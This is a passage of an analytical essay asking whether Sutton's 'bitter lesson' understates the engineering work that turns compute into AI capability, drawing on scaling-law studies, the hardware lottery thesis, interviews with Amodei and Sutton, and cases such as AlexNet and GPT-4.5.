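# Does the Bitter Lesson Understate the Engineering Needed to Turn Compute into Capability?

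## What the bitter lesson says, and the steps from money to capability

The bitter lesson is Richard Sutton's thesis that, in artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit growing computation far outperform methods built on human knowledge of a task. He argued for it from seventy years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The phrase has become industry slang. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, host Sonya Huang told Sutton that it may be the phrase she hears most in her meetings.

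Critics reply that computation achieves nothing by itself. People have to design the chips, connect thousands of them, keep them running and write the programs that use them. The dispute matters for AI forecasts that use growth in computing power as a proxy for growth in capability.

In this debate, compute means the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. Engineers measure a training run in total FLOP (floating-point operations) and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. A general method, such as search or learning, applies to many tasks and improves with more compute. Domain knowledge is human knowledge about a task, such as chess strategy or phonetics, that people write into a system by hand.

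### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the fact that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Yet most researchers, he argues, work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, he writes, "massively more computation inevitably becomes available".

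The price of computation is still falling. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about three times as much computing power after three years and more than fifty times as much after ten. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that his rule of thumb is a doubling every eighteen months, or a factor of a hundred in ten years.

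Cheap computation alone does not give him his conclusion. A program with a useful piece of chess knowledge in it could run on the faster machine too, and keep its advantage. So Sutton needs the further claim that built-in knowledge gets in the way, and he offers three grounds for it: time that researchers spend on knowledge is time they do not spend on exploiting computation, they become attached to the approach they have invested in, and hand-built knowledge complicates a system until general methods no longer fit it well. He concedes that the two approaches need not conflict in principle. His claim is that in practice they do, and he describes the history as a pattern in four parts:

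1. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it pleases the people who do it.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds it back.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton's first case is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent their careers on the special structure of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, but learning mattered as much as search. Programs learned to estimate how good a position was by playing against themselves. In the 1970s, DARPA, the American military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human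 vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, statistical models that needed much more computation. Deep learning later used even more computation and less human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers had programmed systems to look for edges, cylinders and other hand-designed features. Sutton says modern neural networks keep only convolution (the same small filter passed over every part of an image) and a few kinds of invariance.

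The method that survives in every case is either search, in which a program examines many possible moves or answers and keeps the best, or learning, in which it adjusts its parameters to fit data or experience. Sutton singles them out because both can use almost any amount of computation. He also gives a second reason for leaving knowledge out. The contents of minds are endlessly complex, so he argues that people should build in only the methods that can discover such complexity.

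In a set of notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen points out that Sutton says general methods "ultimately" win but doesn't say when, so the claim can't guide a researcher's choices for the next five or ten years. Nielsen guesses, and admits he has no evidence, that the self-taught programs of the late 2010s would have lost badly in 1997 to Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov using custom chips and some 8,000 features for judging a position. His objection doesn't refute the long-run claim, but it does mean that "ultimately" can cover twenty years in which combining knowledge with computation is the better choice.

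### Where engineering appears

In all four histories, approaches built on domain knowledge lose. Sutton never sets compute against the work of making computers fast, and he mentions that work only in passing. He credits the chess victory to a simpler, search-based approach with "special hardware and software". On speech recognition, he writes that the effort to build in knowledge proved a colossal waste once massive computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". He does not say who found the means, how long they took or whether they might have failed. It is also unclear whether he has in mind a new learning algorithm, a faster program or both.

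The ambiguity matters because people put at least three kinds of work into an AI system, and Sutton attacks only one of them, building in domain knowledge. A 1970s speech recogniser with a built-in model of the vocal tract is an example of that kind.

Learning algorithms are different, because people design the procedure and the program gets its knowledge by running it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presents AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and learned the rest by playing against itself. In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a conventional program, and was still the stronger player. (These counts don't measure FLOP, since each AlphaZero position required a pass through a neural network, which takes far more arithmetic than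 a Stockfish evaluation.) *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-player could be both general and strong. Designing it was a major human achievement, and it is the kind of work Sutton recommends.

Systems engineering is the work of making hardware run a given training or inference method quickly and reliably. For example, an engineer might rewrite a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as matrix multiplication, so that the chip spends less time waiting for memory. The same run then finishes sooner and costs less, but the engineer has added no knowledge of chess or phonetics and hasn't changed the learning procedure.

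These categories sometimes overlap. Convolution is part of a learning algorithm, but it also builds in an assumption about images, and Sutton doesn't object to it. Researchers also choose network designs partly because they run well on existing chips, so the choice of algorithm is partly an engineering decision. Still, the distinction is clear enough that we can't judge the value of a good kernel from the defeat of phonetics-based methods in the 1970s.

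### From money to capability

Four conversions lie between a budget and a useful system:

money → chips → operations → lower error → useful capability

The falling price that Sutton describes applies to buying chips. Chip designers and manufacturers do the work at this step, along with the people who build data centres and supply them with electricity. Epoch AI attributes the gain in performance per dollar largely to the chips themselves. Recent chips cost more than their predecessors, but their computing power has grown faster than their price. The exponential trend that Sutton takes as given is therefore the result of an industry's engineering. A laboratory does not have to repeat that engineering because it pays for it in the price of the chip.

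Much less of the engineering for the next step comes with the chips. A chip's peak performance is the FLOP per second it could do if its arithmetic units were never idle, but they often have to wait for data from memory or from other chips. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of peak performance that goes to the operations the model's mathematics requires. Whole clusters also stop when parts fail, so engineers track productive time too, which is the share of a run's clock time that advances training, excluding failures, restarts and lost work. To raise these two shares, systems engineers write kernels, divide the model and its data among thousands of chips, design the network and storage, and regularly save the run's state so it can resume after a fault.

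Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading models since 2018 grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips in a run by 1.69 and the length of the run by 1.53. These three multiply to less than 4.2 because some figures are missing for some models. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of their combined growth came from using more chips for longer, which costs more money, and only a quarter from faster chips. So the falling price of computation, which Sutton calls the ultimate reason for the bitter lesson, accounts for only part of the recent rise in compute, and investors' willingness to pay accounts for much of the rest.

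Epoch had utilisation figures for just 22 models. They suggested growth of about 1.1 times a year, and Epoch left utilisation out of its breakdown because the sample and the trend were both so small. Better utilisation has therefore probably added little to the growth of compute. But a team may have to work very hard to hold utilisation steady while its cluster grows by two thirds every year, and a figure for the change in utilisation doesn't measure that work. Epoch's longer history of training compute may show similar difficulty, since growth slowed once runs passed about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Epoch suggests, without much confidence, that developers could go further only with large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

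Operations become lower error through a training method. Error here means how far a model's predictions miss on data it has not seen, and a scaling law is a fitted curve that relates it to the model's size, its data and its training compute. People improve the exchange rate by inventing better learning algorithms and by choosing better data. Algorithmic efficiency is the name for how few FLOP a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and forecasters often fold it into a single quantity:

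effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

If a laboratory uses ten times the FLOP of a base-year run, and its method needs a third as many FLOP for the same result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Finding such methods takes compute as well as researchers' time. In March 2026, in a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu concluded that companies spend less than half of their research and development compute budgets on final training runs.

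Developers still have to turn a model with low error into something people can use. They train it further on worked examples and on tasks that reward success, and they build a harness, the software that manages the model's context, tools and repeated attempts. This work again depends heavily on domain knowledge. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes recent benchmark gains to billions of dollars paid to PhDs, doctors and other experts for questions, example answers and reasoning aimed at particular skills. Millidge likens this to earlier expert systems, in which programmers wrote specialists' rules directly into code.

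### Sutton's doubts about language models

Much of the current argument about compute concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text. Many people consider them the lesson's greatest success, but Sutton is not so sure. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that LLMs use massive computation and will scale with it until they exhaust the internet, but said they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. LLMs would then fit his pattern as another approach that relied on human knowledge, felt good and eventually stopped improving. He also objected that an LLM has no goal in the world and so gets no signal in ordinary use about whether what it did was right.

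Patel asked why developers could not start from an LLM and add learning from experience. Sutton answered that they could in principle, but that in practice people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. Patel was not persuaded. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he pointed out that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned first from human games and still became superhuman, although AlphaZero was better. Sutton has since put his view more evenly. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that, at a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he treated LLMs as both an example of his lesson and a counterexample, and said that time would tell whether something supersedes them.

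ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* makes the point about data more strongly than Sutton does. It argues that scaling has deepened the dependence on human knowledge, because somebody has to write every good text, whereas a chess program can generate its own games. That seems right about where the knowledge comes from, but it has no bearing on systems engineering. An agent that learned only from experience would need fast kernels and reliable clusters as much as any LLM does.

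### Dismissal or omission

Whether Sutton considers engineering unimportant or only leaves it out depends on how one reads his essay. ICLR Blogposts distinguishes a "soft" reading, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs. Only the hard reading makes engineering unimportant. A few of Sutton's phrases suggest it, above all the claim that more computation "inevitably" becomes available. So does a remark from the MIT lecture, where, The Tech reports, he imagined the core architecture of an AI as "something like five pages of code", in contrast to Windows. But those five pages would still need other software to run, which the remark does not cover.

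The rest of the evidence favours omission. When Patel suggested that hand-tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than compute, Sutton replied "Yep". In the same conversation he credited researchers, not the training algorithm, with whatever ability today's networks have to generalise. He told Sequoia Capital that the lesson is "not saying you don't need fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation. These remarks concern algorithms more than clusters, so they do not establish what he thinks of systems engineers, but they make it hard to argue that he considers human effort worthless.

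The omission does little harm when researchers read the essay as advice, because an engineer who doubles the speed of a kernel is exploiting computation, as Sutton recommends. It does more harm when someone uses the essay to forecast capability from chips alone, because they then assume that the work in between will keep pace. Sutton doesn't promise that it will, and he told Patel that the lesson is an observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy.

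His "Yep" suggests how a defender might fill the gap. Engineers' hours grow more slowly than compute, so by the lesson's logic their contribution should matter less and less. That follows only if more compute can make up for less engineering. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input, such as compute, can replace another, such as researchers' labour. If it is high, a laboratory with clumsy software can compensate by buying more chips, but if it is low, the extra chips will sit idle until engineers get them working.

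## The case that compute does the work and engineering comes along with it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put forward a version of the bitter lesson two years before Sutton's essay. In 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which covered robots and game-playing programs as well as language models. He went over it again with Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a 2026 interview, and said that Sutton's hypothesis is basically the same as his own. In his view clever techniques don't matter very much and only a few things do. He recalled listing seven:

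1. how much raw compute a developer has
2. how much data the developer has
3. how good the data is, and how broad a range it covers
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word of a text or earning a reward for reaching a goal
6. normalisation, or conditioning
7. numerical stability

Amodei treated the last two conditions on the list as one, and they are the only ones that concern engineering. A neural network passes numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers can grow or shrink at each layer until the chip can no longer store them accurately. Training then breaks down, which can waste all the compute used in the run. Developers prevent this by rescaling the numbers between layers (normalisation) and by choosing calculations that don't magnify small rounding errors. Amodei compares the result to laminar flow, in which a liquid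 moves without turbulence.

Amodei accepts that compute needs engineering, but he treats engineering as clearing obstacles. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), he recalled Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, telling him that models "just want to learn". The developer has to supply good data and enough room, and avoid mistakes such as bad numerical conditioning. On this view, engineering stops helping once the obstacles are gone, whereas more compute keeps helping.

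Amodei doesn't say whether "raw compute", the first item on his list, means the chips a laboratory owns or the operations its training run completes. Systems engineers affect how many operations a run gets from those chips, so he has either left their work out or counted it under raw compute. This may be because of how he reached the hypothesis. At the Chinese company Baidu, he was asked to build the best speech recogniser he could, and he already had plenty of data and GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). He added layers, trained for longer and brought in new data, and he saw very consistent patterns. He later saw the same thing in robotics and in the video game Dota. These experiments varied the scale of training, and he doesn't mention any that varied how well the machines ran.

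Amodei now extends the hypothesis to reinforcement learning. Patel objected that reinforcement learning has no published scaling law, unlike the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei replied that other companies have shown scores on mathematics contests rising by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in training time. He said Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks, but gave no figures for them.

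### The scaling hypothesis

The essayist Gwern Branwen made the case at greater length in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). According to the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers find an architecture that they can apply fairly uniformly at any size, such as the self-attention used in today's language models, they need only train larger and larger networks. Sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Gwern contrasts this with a weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind, in which compute is mainly a tool for finding the right algorithms and people still have to invent and refine the parts of a mind piece by piece.

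Gwern's main example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which made it 117 times as large as GPT-2. Without further training, it could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Yet OpenAI had kept a design from early 2018 that Gwern calls obsolete. Gwern says OpenAI did this mostly for convenience, because engineers had already debugged the infrastructure for it.

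That detail supports both sides. An old method given far more compute produced skills nobody had programmed, as the hypothesis requires. But if Gwern is right about the motive, OpenAI chose working infrastructure over a better architecture, which would be odd if infrastructure were easy to replace.

Gwern also argues that large networks are easier to train than small ones. They learn faster and more stably, and simple optimisers (the procedures that turn a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters) do as well as complicated ones. If so, developers need less finesse as their compute grows.

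### Why engineering might follow the chips

A defender of this view can accept that engineering is indispensable and still deny that it limits progress, provided that engineers reliably do the work whenever someone buys the chips. One reason to expect this is that the same engineering helps with many tasks. A fast kernel for matrix multiplication speeds up a network whether it plays Go or transcribes speech, so a laboratory can spread the cost of writing it over every system it trains, whereas the lessons researchers learned in Sutton's chess example were of no use in speech recognition. Sutton's complaint that built-in knowledge makes a method harder to scale also doesn't apply to engineering, since engineers do much of this work in order to scale.

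Some engineering is much less general. Deep Blue's custom chips were useful for little besides chess. Today's software also suits some network designs better than others. Gwern suspects that recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, would have worked about as well as transformers, the design behind GPT-3. But large recurrent networks cost much more to train, and their training is much harder to spread over several machines. Engineering for transformers therefore helps with almost any task, but it also makes switching to another design harder.

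Software can also be reused. Once someone has written a good kernel, or a program that divides a model among thousands of chips, later runs can use it with almost no extra work, so the engineering effort behind each FLOP should fall as runs grow. OpenAI's choice of a debugged design for GPT-3 fits this argument. *GPT 4.5*, Glenn Lockwood's notes on a talk by the OpenAI team that trained that very large model, also fits it. The notes report that the team mostly used kernels written in Triton, a programming language for GPUs, and used standard library operations where the operations mattered little.

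The same talk shows the limits of reuse. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that his team could not have trained GPT-4.5 on the exact software stack used for GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips, so the team had to train across several and change how the system managed its state. For another tenfold increase he wanted a new form of fault tolerance, designed together with the training job, because the existing stack was already about as much as his team could keep up with. Amodei similarly told Patel that in GPT-3's day he knew what a system had to hold in memory, but that he can no longer follow the details, partly because developers have moved to mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Reuse makes it easier to repeat a run at the same scale, but forecasts of fast progress assume runs at scales nobody has tried,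 and GPT-4.5, at least, needed new engineering to reach a new scale.

The most important claim for forecasting is that spending on compute leads companies to hire the engineers they need to use it. Gwern observes that OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary because it needed money both to scale and to hire researchers and engineers who can command salaries in the millions. The same investors pay for the chips and for the people who run them. A company loses money on idle chips, so it has a strong reason to hire someone who can get them working. Gwern adds that powerful models attract funding for more compute. If hiring works this way, a forecaster can track spending on chips and assume that the engineering will follow.

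The years after GPT-3 are a rough test of this case. In October 2020, five months after its announcement, no other model had come close to its size. Gwern thought that Google and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people, and lacked only the conviction that scaling would work. In a 2022 follow-up essay, Gwern reported that several organisations had built their own GPT-3s and that Facebook was releasing one publicly. Critics had begun to dismiss such work as just "engineering".

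We would expect that sequence if engineering follows once a company decides to pay for it. However, Google and Facebook already employed thousands of engineers, so we can learn little from their success about a buyer who starts with only money. Gwern also doesn't count the organisations that tried and failed, and warned in 2020 that people should never underestimate the "tweaking and special sauce" that replication takes. A laboratory that had plenty of chips and still lagged would be direct evidence against the claim.

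Even if money does bring engineering eventually, it may take years. Patel asked Amodei why the context of language models, the amount of text they can take in at once, had grown so little since about 2023. Amodei answered that this was an engineering problem and not a research problem, because a provider has to store and move a great deal of intermediate data in GPU memory. He meant this as reassurance. But on Patel's account the problem had slowed some of the world's best-funded companies for about two years. (Patel may have overstated the delay. He gave 128,000 tokens as the figure for 2023, where a token is a word or part of a word, and Amodei spoke in the same conversation of contexts of a million.)

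### Scaling laws as evidence

The main evidence that compute does the work comes from scaling laws. They use loss as the measure of error. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is higher the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI fitted this curve to its GPT-3 models:

loss = 2.57 × C<sup>−0.048</sup>

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about a tenth, and Gwern calculates that a thousand times as much compute would bring it down to 1.24. If these losses are in natural-logarithm units, as is usual, the probability that the model typically gives to the right token would rise from about 18% to about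 29%.

The formula has no term for the engineers' skill. If skill varied a lot and made a large difference, results should scatter widely around the curve. But Gwern points out that GPT-3's loss continued a trend that OpenAI's researchers had fitted to much smaller models. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that developers can sometimes predict loss to several significant figures, a precision he considers unusual outside physics.

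Amodei was more cautious about which abilities lower loss brings. Developers find it very hard to predict when a model will learn arithmetic or programming, and he compared loss to the average weather and a specific ability to the weather on one day. He also said that nobody has a satisfying explanation of why the curves are so smooth. In Fridman's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said that each supposed barrier had been overcome, either because people found a way around it or because scaling itself was enough. He admitted that only inductive inference supports the belief that this will continue. Where people found a way around a barrier, they deserve part of the credit for keeping progress on the curve.

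### How much the curve depends on tuning

A scaling law describes runs that somebody has tuned well. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) explains that the loss for a given model size and amount of data should ideally be that of the best architecture, trained by the best possible method. In practice, researchers measure one configuration, which they or their predecessors found by searching through architectures and settings. A smooth curve could therefore mean that skill matters little, or that equally skilled people tuned every point on it.

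Two well-known scaling laws disagreed because the teams behind them tuned their models differently. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so with a fixed budget a larger model must train on less text. Kaplan's team found that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power of 0.88, while Hoffmann's team found an exponent of 0.5. Given ten times the compute, a developer who followed Kaplan would use 7.6 times as many parameters and 1.3 times as much text, while one who followed Hoffmann would use 3.2 times as much of each.

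The difference mattered in practice because Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann's team argued that such models had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed larger models with similar compute budgets. For Chinchilla's budget, Kaplan's original formula gives an optimal size of about 3.8 trillion parameters, and a version his team adjusted for batch size gives about 800 billion.

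Porian and colleagues traced the discrepancy with more than 900 training runs. They used models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. They started from settings close to Kaplan's and changed them in stages:

| Stage | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|
| Settings close to Kaplan's | 0.84–0.86 |
| Count the arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
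| Also lower the learning rate over the course of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50–0.52 |

The first correction counts the arithmetic in the last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out. That layer accounts for about 10% of the total in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest.

Developers begin a training run with a warm-up, during which they gradually raise the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens at every model size. For small models, the best length for the whole run was often shorter than that, so they needed extra text just to finish the warm-up. From there, the best amount of text grew only slowly with compute, and most of any extra compute appeared to belong in a larger model.

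Batch size is the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. Kaplan's team used batches of about half a million tokens, so small models were adjusted only a few hundred times in a run. Porian and colleagues closely reproduced Hoffmann's law when they chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting for each model size. The cause Hoffmann's team had suspected, Kaplan's failure to lower the learning rate to suit the length of each run, explained very little of the difference between the two laws.

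### Position and slope

Those who credit compute can reply that tuning only sets the position of the curve relating loss to compute, and that adding compute moves a developer along it. A team that tunes poorly would then have somewhat higher loss at every compute budget, but its loss would fall at the same rate as everyone else's as it added compute, and it could catch up by buying more chips.

The experiments support much of this. At small budgets, a shorter warm-up and better optimiser settings each cut the loss by up to 0.5, a very large amount on this scale. At the largest budgets tested, they made little difference. Porian and colleagues expect scale to ease all three problems, because the last layer becomes a negligible part of the model, a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of the run, and the results depend less on exact settings. This agrees with Gwern's claim that larger networks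 are easier to train. The search for good settings also took only 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, less than a thousandth of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

Lowering the learning rate during a run, by contrast, helped more as compute grew and appeared to make the curve steeper. Architecture can also affect the slope, which Amodei conceded in 2023 would be different for a recurrent network. A team on a shallower curve falls further behind with every increase in compute, so the claim that tuning only sets the curve's position is too strong.

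Position matters a good deal in any case, because the curve is so shallow. On the GPT-3 formula, a team whose loss is 5% too high needs about 2.8 times as much compute to make up the difference, and one whose loss is 10% too high needs about seven times as much. A team can make up for mediocre tuning by buying more compute, but few could afford to do so at the largest scales.

Kaplan's law also shows how a mistake in small training runs can harm large ones. Although a long warm-up barely hurts a large run directly, developers plan large runs by extrapolating from small ones, and the wrong exponent led them to build models too large for their training text. The fading that Porian and colleagues observed may not continue indefinitely. Their largest run used about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, some 4,000 times less than GPT-3.

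The predictability that Amodei and Gwern cite as evidence for compute is partly an engineering achievement. Porian and colleagues found that loss followed a curve they could extrapolate when they tuned the optimiser for each model size. They checked this by training a 901-million-parameter model on a larger budget, and its loss matched the trend. Curves from their other settings extrapolated poorly, and they suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of good tuning. OpenAI said in 2023 that a core component of the GPT-4 project was developing infrastructure and optimisation methods that behave predictably across a wide range of scales, and that this work had allowed it to predict some aspects of the model's performance accurately.

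Scaling laws are also limited as evidence about systems engineering, because they relate loss to the operations a run has performed, regardless of how long those operations took or how many chips stood idle. Bad systems work can therefore prevent a laboratory from getting far along the scaling curve without changing the curve itself. This nearly happened with GPT-4.5. According to the talk that Lockwood quotes, the team got a big performance boost when it fixed several problems during the run, and its estimate of the time to completion fell from about two years to "something tangible".

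## The case that compute works only through human engineering

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton in *A Better Lesson* about a week after Sutton's essay appeared in March 2019. He argued that AI's successes still depended on human ingenuity, which researchers had only moved to places where Sutton did not count it.

One of those places is the design of the network. Image-labelling systems of the time relied on convolution, which people had built in so that a network could recognise an object anywhere in the picture. Brooks thought a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. Another place is the training set. A network for self-driving cars had mistaken a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know stop signs are red, but the network could not work out a sign's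 true colour from the pixels. Developers might fix the fault with a far larger set of labelled images, but Brooks considered that another way of building in human knowledge, since people write the labels.

He also pointed out that someone has to choose the training regime for each problem, and that designers of special-purpose chips study which shortcuts leave a network's results unchanged. He therefore wanted researchers to count everything a solution takes, including ingenuity and energy. He noted that a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for its computing, whereas a human brain needs 20.

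Brooks offers no measure of ingenuity, so we can't tell from his argument whether AI now takes more or less of it. Two of his forecasts have also been wrong so far. He cited computer architects who thought the doubling time for a chip's computing power was stretching from one year to twenty, but according to Epoch AI, the chips in leading training runs have doubled in speed about every two years since 2018. He also expected every new machine learning problem to require new hardware, but developers use the same GPUs for images, speech and text. Brooks was right that ingenuity would move into the chips, since designers achieved part of the speed-up by specialising them for the arithmetic of neural networks.

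Shimon Whiteson, a reinforcement learning researcher at Oxford, also disagreed with Sutton in 2019. According to a later blog post by Peike Li, Whiteson called his reply the "Sweet Lesson". He argued that many methods that scale, including attention, self-play and reinforcement learning itself, are human inventions. Li thinks the two lessons describe the same contest at different layers. For example, networks now learn the visual features that people used to design, but people still design the networks. Li reports that in three years nobody had found a design that beats the transformer at equal compute.

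### Designing the method and running the machine

Brooks and Whiteson mostly discuss architectures and training data. The claim that people must also work hard to make machines run the method is separate.

The evidence on architectures is mixed. In *The bitter lesson six years on*, Nottingham describes the Vision Transformer, which drops convolution and instead cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. It reached the best results of its time once its developers had trained it on more than 300 million images. Scale can therefore replace convolution, the built-in assumption that Brooks chose as his main example, but doing so takes much more data and computation, as he predicted. Whiteson would point out that people invented the mechanism that replaced convolution.

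None of this weakens the claim about systems. Sutton could be entirely right about architectures and still have left out most of the engineering work. A network with fewer built-in assumptions needs more training, so its developers depend more heavily on fast kernels and reliable clusters.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, says that a research idea has won the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. A good idea can likewise fail because nobody has a machine that runs it well.

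Her main example is the long delay before deep learning succeeded. Researchers first described backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how each parameter contributed to a network's error, in 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 researchers had combined it with convolutional networks, but the field still took more than twenty years to accept deep networks as promising.

Hooker attributes much of the delay to the CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. A CPU can carry out almost any set of instructions, but it works through them in sequence and fetches its data through a single channel to memory. Neural networks mostly multiply large matrices, so a CPU training one soon runs out of memory bandwidth. Researchers had argued in the 1980s that networks would need massively parallel machines, but most of the parallel machines built then were meant for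 logic programs. A few teams designed neural network chips but gave up because custom silicon cost too much and had no consumer market.

Video games eventually created that market. Engineers had developed GPUs to draw graphics, which requires many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers found that the same chips could train neural networks. Neural networks had also lacked suitable software. The standard AI languages, LISP and Prolog, suited programs made of logical rules, and Hooker dates the first convenient alternative for networks to 1992.

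CPUs became vastly faster between the 1980s and the 2000s, yet deep learning took off only after researchers moved to GPUs, which suggests that cheap computation is not enough. This history also weakens the case for crediting AI's own engineers, because the gaming industry paid for GPUs and designed them for graphics.

Hooker believes that the lottery continues. Capsule networks, for instance, were designed to correct some weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. Their unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, whose designers had optimised them for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about language models. It suggests that text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in several steps, could lose out because current hardware favours transformers.

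Nobody can say whether capsule networks would have won on suitable chips. Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to model. This difficulty affects her whole thesis, since showing that an idea won because of its hardware requires knowing how its rivals would have done on hardware made for them.

The word "lottery" also suggests more luck than is now involved. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a market to aim at. By Hooker's own figures, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and pays off only if demand lasts more than three years. Companies will therefore build chips for a method that already earns money, but an untested method has no such backing. This supports the view that engineering follows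 investment, at least for today's dominant methods.

Hooker also writes that programmers neglected efficient software for decades because they trusted faster chips to make up for it. This observation favours Sutton. Compute did substitute for engineering in those years, because a programmer with slow code could wait for the next machine.

### AlexNet and the 16,000 cores

Computer vision is one of Sutton's examples of progress through computation. The turning point came in 2012 with AlexNet, a convolutional network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. In that year's ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at each photograph's label. AlexNet missed 15.3% of the labels, while the runner-up missed 26.2%.

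The basic method was more than twenty years old, but running it at this size took new systems work. The team wrote its own GPU code for convolution and the other operations used in training. Memory limits also shaped the architecture. The network was too large for the three gigabytes of memory on one graphics card, so the team split it between two and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

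The AlexNet paper nevertheless drew a conclusion much like Sutton's. Although the team had just done the engineering themselves, the paper said all their experiments suggested that results would improve if one simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

GPUs alone had not been enough. Hooker cites papers on running neural networks on GPUs from as early as 2004, eight years before AlexNet. Faster GPUs, better code and the 1.2 million labelled images of ImageNet arrived in between, and we can't tell from the dates how much each contributed.

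Another pair of vision projects comes closer to a controlled comparison. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues did the same task with, by Hooker's count, two CPU cores and four GPUs. (Coates's team gave three machines in its own abstract, so Hooker's figures may describe only one of them.)

The comparison counts processors, not FLOP, and a GPU performs far more operations per second than a CPU core, so the second team did not necessarily need thousands of times less compute. The comparison does show how much cheaper a task becomes on hardware that suits it, and that cost determines who can attempt the task. A university group could buy a few GPUs but not 16,000 cores.

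The Google project also shows that Hooker overstates her case when she says that people could not train deep networks on CPUs. Google trained one on 16,000 CPU cores. A buyer with enough money could make up for unsuitable chips by using more of them, but Google still had to write software that kept all those cores working on one network.

### What Deep Blue's engineers built

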